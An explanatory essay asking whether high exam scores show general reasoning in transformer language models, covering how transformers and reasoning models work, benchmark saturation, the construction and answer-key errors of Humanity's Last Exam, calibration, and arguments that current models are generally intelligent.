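# Do high scores on hard exams show that transformer language models can reason generally?

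## What is claimed, and about which models

A language model is a program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the program again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models, and nearly all well-known language models use a neural network design called the transformer.

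Researchers mostly measure these models with exams in mathematics, law, medicine and other subjects, using questions whose answers a computer can check. As the models improved, the exams got harder. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 expert-written questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* and excluded any that the leading models of the day could answer. By late 2026 the best models answer most of them.

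People disagree about what high scores show. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, think the matter is settled. Their comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concludes that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted by the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Phan and colleagues claimed much less for their own exam, writing that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions, which have one fixed answer. General reasoning is broader, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, defines it as solving unfamiliar problems by applying rules and combining evidence, rather than drawing on subject knowledge or remembered patterns. By that definition, a good part of any exam in medicine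 or law tests something other than general reasoning.

### How a transformer produces text

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a way to translate between languages. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper's English–German model had a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the 2017 model, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

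The first job, attention, moves information between tokens. From each vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps their dot products from growing so large that training becomes very slow. In "the piano didn't fit through the door because it was too wide", attention lets the vector for "it" take in information about the piano. The layer also has a small feed-forward network that transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

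Developers choose the number of layers when they build the model. The 2017 translator had six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation. Google's page for its Gemma 4 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 30 layers for one version. So each token gets the same number of layers of computation whether the question is hard or easy, and a model that must answer immediately has to do all the work in one pass through those layers.

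### Pretraining, chains of thought and reasoning models

A new network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, developers feed it enormous amounts of text. At each token, the network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Developers don't teach it grammar or chemistry separately. The parameters tend to capture whatever helps predict the next token, which may include general methods as well as particular facts and exam answers.

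OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, reports that the model's training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI lists web crawls, archives from partner organisations, material that professionals wrote for the purpose, and text that earlier OpenAI models generated, some of it meant to train reasoning. It collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, so the training text could in principle include any exam whose questions were on the public web before then.

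A chain of thought is text that the model writes between the question and its answer. Take an invented exam question:

> Eight violinists swap instruments so that nobody plays her own and Anna gets Berta's violin. In how many ways can they do this?

The answer is 2,119. One way to find it is to count the swaps in which nobody keeps her own violin. Starting with one player, the counts are 0, 1, 2, 9, 44, 265, 1,854 and 14,833, where each number from the third on is the sum of the previous two multiplied by one less than the number of players. With eight players, Anna is equally likely to get any of the seven other violins, and 14,833 divided by 7 is 2,119. A model that answers immediately has to do all this in a single pass, while one that writes out the series first gets a new pass for every token, and attention gives each pass access to the numbers already written.

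At first, users got chains of thought by prompting the model to go step by step. Developers then began to train models to do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. For exam-like problems, the model writes several attempts, a checker marks the final answers, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. People now call models trained this way reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that such training leads the company's models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Google now offers reasoning as an option in its openly downloadable models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a thinking mode in which the model writes a reasoning trace before answering.

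OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. R1 was trained with a form of reinforcement learning that, according to Stanford HAI, compares groups of the model's outputs against preset rules and needs neither labelled examples nor a separate model to judge them. The newspaper Mint reports that on a test of high-school competition mathematics, OpenAI's best model solved 23% of the hardest problems in mid-2023, and its successor scored 95% on the test by the end of 2024. The two figures may not cover the same problems, and other things changed in those eighteen months, but a jump of that size is hard to explain without reinforcement learning.

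This kind of training needs answers that a machine can mark. Machine marking is easy in mathematics and code but hard in most other work. Exam writers need such answers too, and Phan and colleagues required every question to have one that was unambiguous and easy to verify. Exam scores should therefore rise faster than other abilities under this training, whether or not general reasoning is also improving.

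### The network and the system around it

Calling the strongest models transformers is partly an assumption. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers data and training in a few short paragraphs and doesn't give the architecture, number of layers or number of parameters. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* does describe that model as a transformer-based "mixture of experts", a variant that sends each token through only some of the parameters. (In one Gemma 4 model, about 3.8 billion of 25.2 billion parameters are active at a time.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 14 companies on what they disclose. Training data was the weakest area, as in 2023 and 2024, and only two companies got more than half of the points for computing resources. Stanford HAI counts the most capable models among the least transparent. The leading models are probably transformers in some form,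 but they may include additions that outsiders don't know about.

The system that takes an exam can also include software besides the network. Many models can call tools. The model writes a structured request, other software runs a web search or a calculation, and the result is added to the text. The software that manages this process and controls what information the model keeps between steps is called the harness. The harness can affect scores so much that the ranking of coding models Stanford HAI reproduces from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, includes only results from one common harness.

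A model's score can depend on its settings even when it uses no tools. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, Stanford HAI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 43.3% with reasoning effort set to "high" and 52.9% at "extra high", so the model has no single score on that test.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the usual score is the percentage of right answers. The rule can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt. With one attempt per question, it scores about 30%. With five independent attempts, if any right answer counts, it scores about 83%. A percentage is hard to interpret unless the number of attempts, the tools and the settings are also reported.

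Benchmarks also become easier for models over time. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers gave a set of grade-school word problems to children between nine and twelve, who scored 60%, and to a model, which scored 55%, a result that Mint reports elated the researchers. Two years later the company's best model got through the same exam easily. When MMLU, a multiple-choice test with nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, and blind guessing would have scored 25%. By January 2025 models scored above 90%, which Phan and colleagues gave as their reason for building a harder exam. On the hardest subset of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Stanford HAI puts the expert baseline at 81.2% and the best model of 2025 at 93%.

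The usual word for this is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when statistics can't separate the top models and their scores lie near the ceiling. To measure it they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get $R$, and compute

$$S = \exp(-R^2)$$

so that $S$ approaches 1 as the gap disappears into the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 came out at 0.7 or higher, which they count as high saturation.

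That count depends heavily on how saturation is calculated. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 questions, the best model in Stanford HAI's early-2026 ranking has 91.2% and the fifth 88.6%. The formula of Akhtar and colleagues puts the standard error of this gap at about 4 points, which gives $S \approx 0.67$, just short of high saturation. But they treat the 12,000 questions as if there were only about 110 (the square root), so that huge tests don't dominate the comparison. Counting all 12,000 reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points and $S$ to practically zero. When they checked this choice, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. They also take the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which the top five models all get 30% can count as saturated.

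Top models still bunch together at high scores on many older tests. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is good, a full score may mean that models have mastered the task. It may also mean that the test can no longer distinguish between them and misses weaknesses that a better test would expose.

### Three steps from a score to general reasoning

The argument that high exam scores show general reasoning in transformers depends on three separate claims, and someone can accept one and reject the next. The question about the violinists shows where each claim could fail.

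**The model worked the answer out.** The marking software checks only the final answer, 2,119. The model may have built up the series and divided by seven. It may instead have seen the question, or a similar one, in its training text, or found it with a search tool during the test. The score is the same in each case. One check is to change eight violinists to nine, which makes the answer 16,687; a model that had only stored the old answer would fail. A model that passes may still be recalling the method, because the series is in many textbooks. Most people would call that working it out, since a student who did the same would get full marks. But it means that the difference between recall and reasoning is a matter of how much of the solution the model already had.

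**One claim is that working out exam answers shows ability on unfamiliar tasks.** Suppose the model really does solve the violin question, with nine players or with ninety. The question states every rule, guarantees that an answer exists, and belongs to a family of problems that mathematicians have studied for centuries. An orchestra manager who needs a rotation plan may have one violin on loan and two players who refuse to share, with no record of which matters more and no clear test of when the plan is good enough. Solving the exam question is some evidence that the model could help the manager, though not much. In people, skill at exams and skill at such open-ended tasks often go together, which is one reason schools and employers use exams. To find out whether they also go together in a system that has practised on millions of checkable problems, we need to test it on tasks that look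 nothing like an exam.

**Today's models show only some of what the transformer design can do.** With 800 violinists, the answer would have nearly 2,000 digits. A model with a calculator tool can produce it in seconds by writing a short program, but that success comes from the network and the tool together. A network working alone would have to carry out a very long calculation in its chain of thought without a mistake. If it succeeded, that would prove that a transformer can do at least this much. If it failed, that would show only that this particular network, after its particular training, could not. Neither result would establish the upper limit of the design, which is partly a mathematical question about what transformers can compute. OpenAI doesn't publish the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, so even a correct answer from that model would be evidence about transformers only if we assume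 it is one.

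## Humanity's Last Exam: construction, scores and errors

Humanity's Last Exam has become standard evidence about how well language models reason, so it matters where its questions came from and how many of its answers are right. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, made the exam and released it in January 2025. They published their full account a year later in Nature, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

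### How the makers chose the questions

The makers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and others with graduate degrees.

Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a worked solution, and software put the question to several leading models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

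Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers picked the final questions from those. They published one set and kept another private to check later whether models do better on the public questions. The public set had 3,000 questions when Phan and colleagues first described it. It now has 2,500, after the makers asked the public to report errors and looked for questions that a web search could answer. When a model answered a question correctly only with search, someone checked by hand and removed the question if the answer was easy to find. The leading models scored about the same afterwards.

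Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science for 10%, physics for 9%, and humanities and social science together for 9%. About 14% of the questions include an image. About 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer such as a number, a name or a formula.

A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks the answers. The makers give it the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response, and instruct it to judge only whether the two answers match. It has to recognise, for example, that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same.

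### Two sample questions

One of the computer science questions in the Nature article is about a random process on a network of points joined by lines. Two numbered counters start on two points that share a line. At each step, a coin toss decides which counter moves, and that counter goes to a randomly chosen neighbour of the other. The task is to identify the class of networks for which every legal placement of the counters becomes equally likely in the long run, wherever they started.

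A network is bipartite if you can colour its points black and white so that every line joins a black point to a white one. The solver has to choose between five kinds of network: connected, connected and bipartite, connected and non-bipartite, connected with three lines at every point, and non-bipartite with the same number of lines at every point.

The solution starts from the fact that each move is exactly as likely as its reverse. If the counter that stays put has four neighbours, the other counter is equally likely to land on each of them, including the one it came from. So if all placements are equally likely now, they will still be equally likely after the next move, on any network. It remains to check whether the counters can get from every placement to every other. They can't if the network is in separate pieces or if it is bipartite, because on a bipartite network a counter that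 starts on a black point always moves to a neighbour of the other counter's white point, which is black again. A connected network that isn't bipartite contains a loop with an odd number of points, and the counters can swap places by going round it. So the answer is connected non-bipartite networks.

The question can mislead people who rely on memory. In a better-known process, a single walker steps to random neighbours, and its long-run chances of being at each point are equal only if every point has the same number of lines. Someone who remembered that result would probably pick one of the two options about equal numbers of lines.

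Another sample question needs almost no reasoning. Hummingbirds have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, inside the sheet of tendon where the muscle that lowers the tail attaches. The question asks how many paired tendons this bone supports. Someone who has read the right anatomical description can answer at once, but anyone else has very little to work from. Both questions are worth one point, so the total score doesn't show which kind a model got right.

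### Why the first scores were so low

Among the models used to filter the questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Guessing at random on only the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each, would score up to 4.8% on average. Three of the four models scored below that because the makers had removed the questions that these models could answer.

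Fewer than one attempt in five produced a question hard enough to pass the filter. Contributors could rework a question and try again, so one question could account for several attempts, but the models could evidently answer much of what experts first thought of asking.

Models scored above zero because their answers vary from run to run. A model with a 10% chance of getting a question right will probably miss it at the filter, so the question stays in the exam, where the model again has a 10% chance. For this reason the exam's makers warn against reading much into small gains near zero.

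DeepSeek R1 wasn't used to filter the questions, and it scored 8.5% on the text-only ones, about the same as o1. So the questions were hard for that generation of models in general. But the early scores are a poor measure of how far the models were behind human experts, because the makers selected questions that models missed and didn't also select questions that experts missed.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

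Scores with and without tools should be reported separately. Scale AI's official leaderboard excludes tools, which is one reason the video-call company Zoom gives for running its own ranking, the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*.

The table below lists models' scores without tools. The first four come from the Nature article and the fifth from Scale AI's leaderboard of 1 May 2026. The last two come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. It published the sixth on 9 June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the seventh was on its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page in October.

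| Model | Year of model | Score without tools | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.7% | exam's makers |
| o1 | 2024 | 8.0% | exam's makers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | exam's makers |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | exam's makers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 46.4% | Scale AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 53% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 61.4% | Artificial Analysis |

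In early 2025 the exam's makers thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the highest score was still 48.4% as of 12 February 2026, achieved by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses much more computation on each answer.

Small differences between these scores don't mean much. With 2,500 questions, chance alone moves a score of around 60% by about two points either way, so Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which got 59.1%, are hard to tell apart. Scale Labs, which publishes the official leaderboard, groups models by whether their differences are statistically significant. Scores also depend on grading, and they rose slightly after Artificial Analysis updated its grading for several tests, including this one, in August 2026.

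Some of the latest scores come from more than one model. In Claude Fable 5's run, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions as a fallback. This probably changed the total very little, since Opus 4.8 was the next best model in June, about seven points behind. The whole run, including the fallback, cost about $2,200, or just under 90 cents a question. Claude Opus 5.5's score also comes from a setup with a fallback.

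The best-known early result with tools is from OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. It scored 26.6% in 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. That is more than three times o1's score without tools and about the same as GPT-5's later score without them. Some of the gain over o1 came from a newer underlying model rather than from search. A system with search may also find the exam's questions online.

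*Humanity's Last Exam* groups the answers of six reasoning models by length and reports that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling in length, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. The paper concludes that a larger reasoning budget isn't always best, but the data don't really establish that, because models tend to write the most on questions where they are stuck. Testing whether extra reasoning hurts would require giving the same model the same questions with different limits on reasoning length.

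### Confidence in wrong answers

The makers also asked each model to state how confident it was in every answer, from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. To measure how far a model is from this, you sort its answers into groups by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and combine the gaps:

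$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right)^2}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. A model that claimed 90% confidence on every answer and got 5% right would have an error of 85 points. GPT-4o's error was 89 points and o1's was 83, so both models reported high confidence on nearly every question while getting nearly all of them wrong.

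The filter would produce calibration errors this large even in a perfectly calibrated model. If a model gives 90% confidence on 1,000 questions, it should get about 900 right. When it is asked again about only the 100 it missed, it will claim 90% confidence again and get almost none right, for an error close to 90 points. The first calibration figures are therefore weak evidence of how these models behave on ordinary questions.

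Calibration errors for later models are more informative, because those models weren't used to filter the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 72 points, and GPT-5 had 50. On Scale AI's leaderboard in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 51 and GPT-5.4 Pro had 38, although their accuracy was almost the same. Both were still badly overconfident. However, some answers counted as confident mistakes are correct, because the exam's answer is wrong.

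### Wrong answers in the answer key

The makers didn't expect reviewers to check every solution in full. Many questions were so specialised that reviewers mainly checked whether a question fitted the guidelines, and the makers relied on the contributor for the answer.

The filter made this problem worse. If the contributor's answer was wrong and the models gave the right one, the software marked them wrong and passed the question on to reviewers. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts came with a wrong answer, nearly all of those 2,100 attempts would get through, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

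In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, concluding that about 30% of the answers were likely wrong. The exam's makers replied in the Nature article with a review covering biology, chemistry and health. When several experts reviewed each question and could discuss it, they disputed about 18% of the answers. When one objection was enough to flag a question, the figure was 25%. In several cases, one reviewer knew of information essential to confirming an answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

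The makers also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up. That may well explain some of the disagreement, but it also means outsiders have to take those answers on trust. Nearly one answer in five is disputed, which is a lot for an exam that is supposed to have unambiguous answers.

The exam's makers estimate a lower error rate for the exam as a whole. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with faults like those found, and repeated the process with 200 more. After that, the experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the answers.

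In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen language models, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately, and several models attempted each question eight times to help identify suspicious answers. Staff experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed faulty but fixable, two teams independently proposed repairs and staff experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

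More than 668 of the answers are right. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so most doubtful questions in the humanities or engineering were classed as uncertain, whatever was wrong with them. Many of the 1,143 revisions also changed only the explanation, which the marking software does not use.

Some of the errors are plain mistakes. One question concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up language models in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. It asks how often the second model accepts a draft if both models are the same. The exam's answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in different operations. But the question is about the algorithm, which accepts a token with probability

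$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

and if the two probabilities are equal, this is exactly 1. In another case, the exam put the damage behind a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye in the wrong part of the brainstem. Among faulty answers in biology and medicine, 97% were simply incorrect, as opposed to incomplete or badly formatted.

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, averaging five attempts. They put the gain at 7 to 10 points on the whole exam, and at 30 to 40 points on the questions where they had edited the question or the answer. Four of the models show the pattern:

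| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

You can estimate the share of edited questions from these scores. If the other questions stayed the same, the gain on the whole exam should equal the gain on the edited questions multiplied by their share. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the edited questions, which gives a share of 26%. Of the seven models with published figures, five give 26% and the other two give 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had an error in the question or answer. If questions with images are similar, roughly four in ten of the 1,143 revisions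 changed only the explanation.

A quarter is probably too high an estimate of wrong answers, since some edits only repaired garbled notation. In computer science, garbled notation accounted for 95% of the faults in the wording of questions. But the 689 uncertain questions may contain more wrong answers. The makers' 15% and HLE-Verified's 26% give a reasonable range for the whole exam.

The corrected questions were fairly easy for the models. By the same arithmetic, Grok 4.1 Fast answers about 24% of the untouched questions correctly but 43% of the corrected ones, and all the models get between 43% and 53% of the corrected ones, however much their scores differ elsewhere. I'd expect this if many of these questions got into the exam only because the answer key was wrong and correct model answers were marked as failures. But the repair process also used models' answers as evidence, so the corrections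 may lean towards the answers models tend to give. There's no sign that they favour Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained 8.2 points, about the same as its rivals.

### How wrong answers cap a score

On a 100-question version of the exam with 15 wrong answers in the key, a solver who answered every question correctly would score 85, because the software would mark 15 correct answers as mistakes. With 26 wrong answers in the key, the same solver would score 74.

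The cap also changes how to read a score below it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4%, or about 61 marks per 100 questions. If 15 of every 100 answers in the key are wrong and the model got no marks on those questions, it answered 61 of the 85 sound questions correctly, or 72%. If 26 are wrong, it answered 61 of 74 correctly, or 82%. The 82% is too high, because models sometimes earn marks on faulty questions. In the HLE-Verified tests, they matched the original answer on 8% to 20% of the questions that later needed editing. If Opus 5.5 got 5 marks that way, it answered 56 of the 74 sound questions correctly, or 76%. So the model probably answers about three-quarters of the sound questions correctly.

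Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That is hard to reconcile with an answer key that is 15% wrong, unless errors are rarer in the fields where those experts were tested or the experts make the same mistakes as the contributors. If a model scored 95% on such an exam, the most likely explanation would be that it had seen the key, since it would have to match at least 10 of the 15 wrong answers in every 100 questions.

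Correcting the answer key changes the models' scores more than their ranking. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro stayed ahead of GPT-5.2, though its lead shrank from 7 points to 5. Calibration also improved, with GPT-5.2's error falling from 45 to 36 points on the whole exam and from 63 to 28 on the edited questions. A good part of its apparent overconfidence on those questions therefore came from correct answers that the original key marked wrong.

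### The shorter replacement

In September 2026 the makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with it in its overall index on 27 October. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, each model gets one attempt per question and no tools, and a language model marks the answers. Images appear in 272 of the questions (Artificial Analysis, *AI Model Evaluations*), about twice the share in the original.

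The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the new set and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%. Opus 5.5 scored nearly 7 points higher than on the original set. Cleaner answers would produce a rise of about that size, but the mix of questions also changed. The highest scores reported by late 2026 are 80.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 72.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though those runs may not have used the same settings as Artificial Analysis.

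Half of the questions in HLE-Diamond test reasoning and half test knowledge, a distinction the original exam did not make. A total score of 68% could come from 86% on knowledge and 50% on reasoning, or from the reverse, so the total alone doesn't show how well a model did on the reasoning questions.

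## The case that exam scores are evidence of general intelligence

People who see general intelligence in today's language models usually point to the range of things one model does well, rather than to a single test such as Humanity's Last Exam. They argue that we should accept the same evidence of general intelligence from a machine that we accept from a person. Chen and colleagues made this argument in a Nature comment in February 2026, and models' exam scores have risen since then.

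### The definition

They start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. A pocket calculator has depth in arithmetic but no breadth, so it isn't generally intelligent.

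The authors also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of every task, since nobody has that. It also doesn't require working the way a human brain does or outperforming humans. Chen says, "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too" (LLMs are large language models). So the comparison is with one person, who may know no chemistry and speak one language, rather than with everything humanity can do.

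They deliberately leave the boundary vague, arguing that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and that we can recognise clear cases without one. They also assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does. Critics have disputed the wording, and *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

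### Three levels of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence by how demanding it is. The lowest level, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In that test, a judge chats by text and guesses whether the other party is human. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the real humans as human.

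The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to the paper, models have reached the first two levels. Its conclusion doesn't depend on the superhuman level, because very few people reach it either.

The olympiad evidence improved within months. In *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*, the Korean journalist 장 (2026) describes a test in which a former Google engineer gave seven models the six problems of the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 all scored 42 out of 42, as have 30 of the 4,347 human contestants over the past seven years. Unlike the contestants, however, the models worked on versions of the problems in Lean 4, a formal language that lets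 software check a proof step by step, and Kimi K3 took more than 17 hours, while contestants get nine.

### From behaviour to intelligence

Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge whether other people do. We infer people's understanding from what they say and do and from the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models.

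In what philosophers call inference to the best explanation, you accept the hypothesis that accounts for the evidence better than any alternative. Suppose a student gets full marks in physics, history and English. Unless something suggests that she bought the answers, her teachers will conclude that she understands the subjects. Proponents of this argument think general intelligence explains a model's results in the same way.

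This reasoning doesn't mention how the model works, so it applies to transformers whatever theorists expected of the design.

### Objections and replies

Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on truly new problems. An exam that nobody outside the examining body has seen is a fairly good test of that prediction.

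Another objection is that real understanding requires an internal picture of the world, or world model, which language models lack. Chen and colleagues answer that having a world model only requires being able to say what would happen if circumstances were different. This is a low bar, but many reasoning exams test that ability, for example by asking whether a conclusion would still hold if one of its assumptions were false.

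Models also state false things with confidence. The authors reply that this is becoming less common, and that people have false memories and cognitive biases but are still intelligent. The comparison with people shows that errors don't rule out intelligence, but it is a less convincing defense of overconfidence. Experts usually have some idea which of their answers may be wrong, whereas leading models were still badly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam in May 2026.

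A child learns a concept from a few examples, while a model needs enormous amounts of text. One reply to this objection is that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but if both then took up an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the faster learner. The speed of learning therefore matters if general intelligence includes picking up new skills.

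The replies about autonomy and bodies matter for exams because exams test only written answers to set questions. If general intelligence required setting your own goals or moving around in the world, no written exam could establish it. The authors compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which we could call intelligent even if it only answered questions. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

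Finally, they complain that people hold machines to stricter standards than they hold each other. They say industry leaders ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries because these would make AI profitable. The complaint is reasonable, since a sceptic who adds a new requirement after each success can never be proved wrong. But people can also have good reason to change their minds about a test. Many thought that playing chess well required general intelligence until chess programs won without it. It would be fairer to agree on the test before anyone knows the result.

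### One model, many subjects

The novelist Robin Sloan, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, makes the argument from breadth. Developers trained every earlier landmark AI for one purpose, such as playing Go (AlphaGo) or predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold). They trained language models for a purpose too, predicting text, but the models could do many things that nobody had designed them to do.

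Researchers first made this case at length about GPT-4 in 2023. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" showed the model solving new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Entrance exams now provide more systematic evidence. On Japan's common university entrance test of January 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine, according to 동아일보's *日수능시험 치른 챗GPT와 제미나이…승자는 누구?* (2026). Cram schools put the average candidate's score at about 60%, and ChatGPT had scored 66% in 2024.

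The Japanese company LifePrompt also tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, without web search, on the harder exams that the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto set themselves. These exams require written answers, and teachers from a large cram school marked the answers by the standards they use for real candidates. 장 reports that the model scored 503.59 out of 550 on Tokyo's science exam, about 50 points more than the best successful applicant to the track that leads to the medical school.

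High scores across many subjects are unlikely to come from tricks, because a trick that works on geometry questions won't help with Japanese history, so each subject would need its own. Nobody built GPT-5.2 for the Kyoto exam, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is close to practising for exams, so developers did prepare the models to some extent.

### A perfect score on the LSAT

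The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, requires no legal knowledge. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions about the logic and meaning of arguments and longer passages, so the test comes closer to measuring reasoning alone than an exam in law or medicine does.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the April 2025 LSAT, which has 50 questions on logical reasoning and 27 on reading. All eight models' training data ended before that month, and Ku sent each question separately so that a model couldn't use one question as a clue to another. Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 right with a prompt that only asked for the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 also got a perfect score with two other prompts. GPT-5 missed one question, which still converts to the top score of 180. The median score of students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174, and GPT-4 scored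 163 in 2023.

The perfect score involved some luck. In four other runs, Kimi K2 Thinking got between 74 and 76 of the 77 questions right. It answered 97.2% of 1,037 older LSAT questions correctly, and a model with that accuracy would get all 77 right about one time in nine if its errors fell at random. The strong models' consistency is better evidence than any one perfect run. Five of the six large models got more than 97% of the older questions right, and neither rewording the prompt nor shuffling the answer options made much difference.

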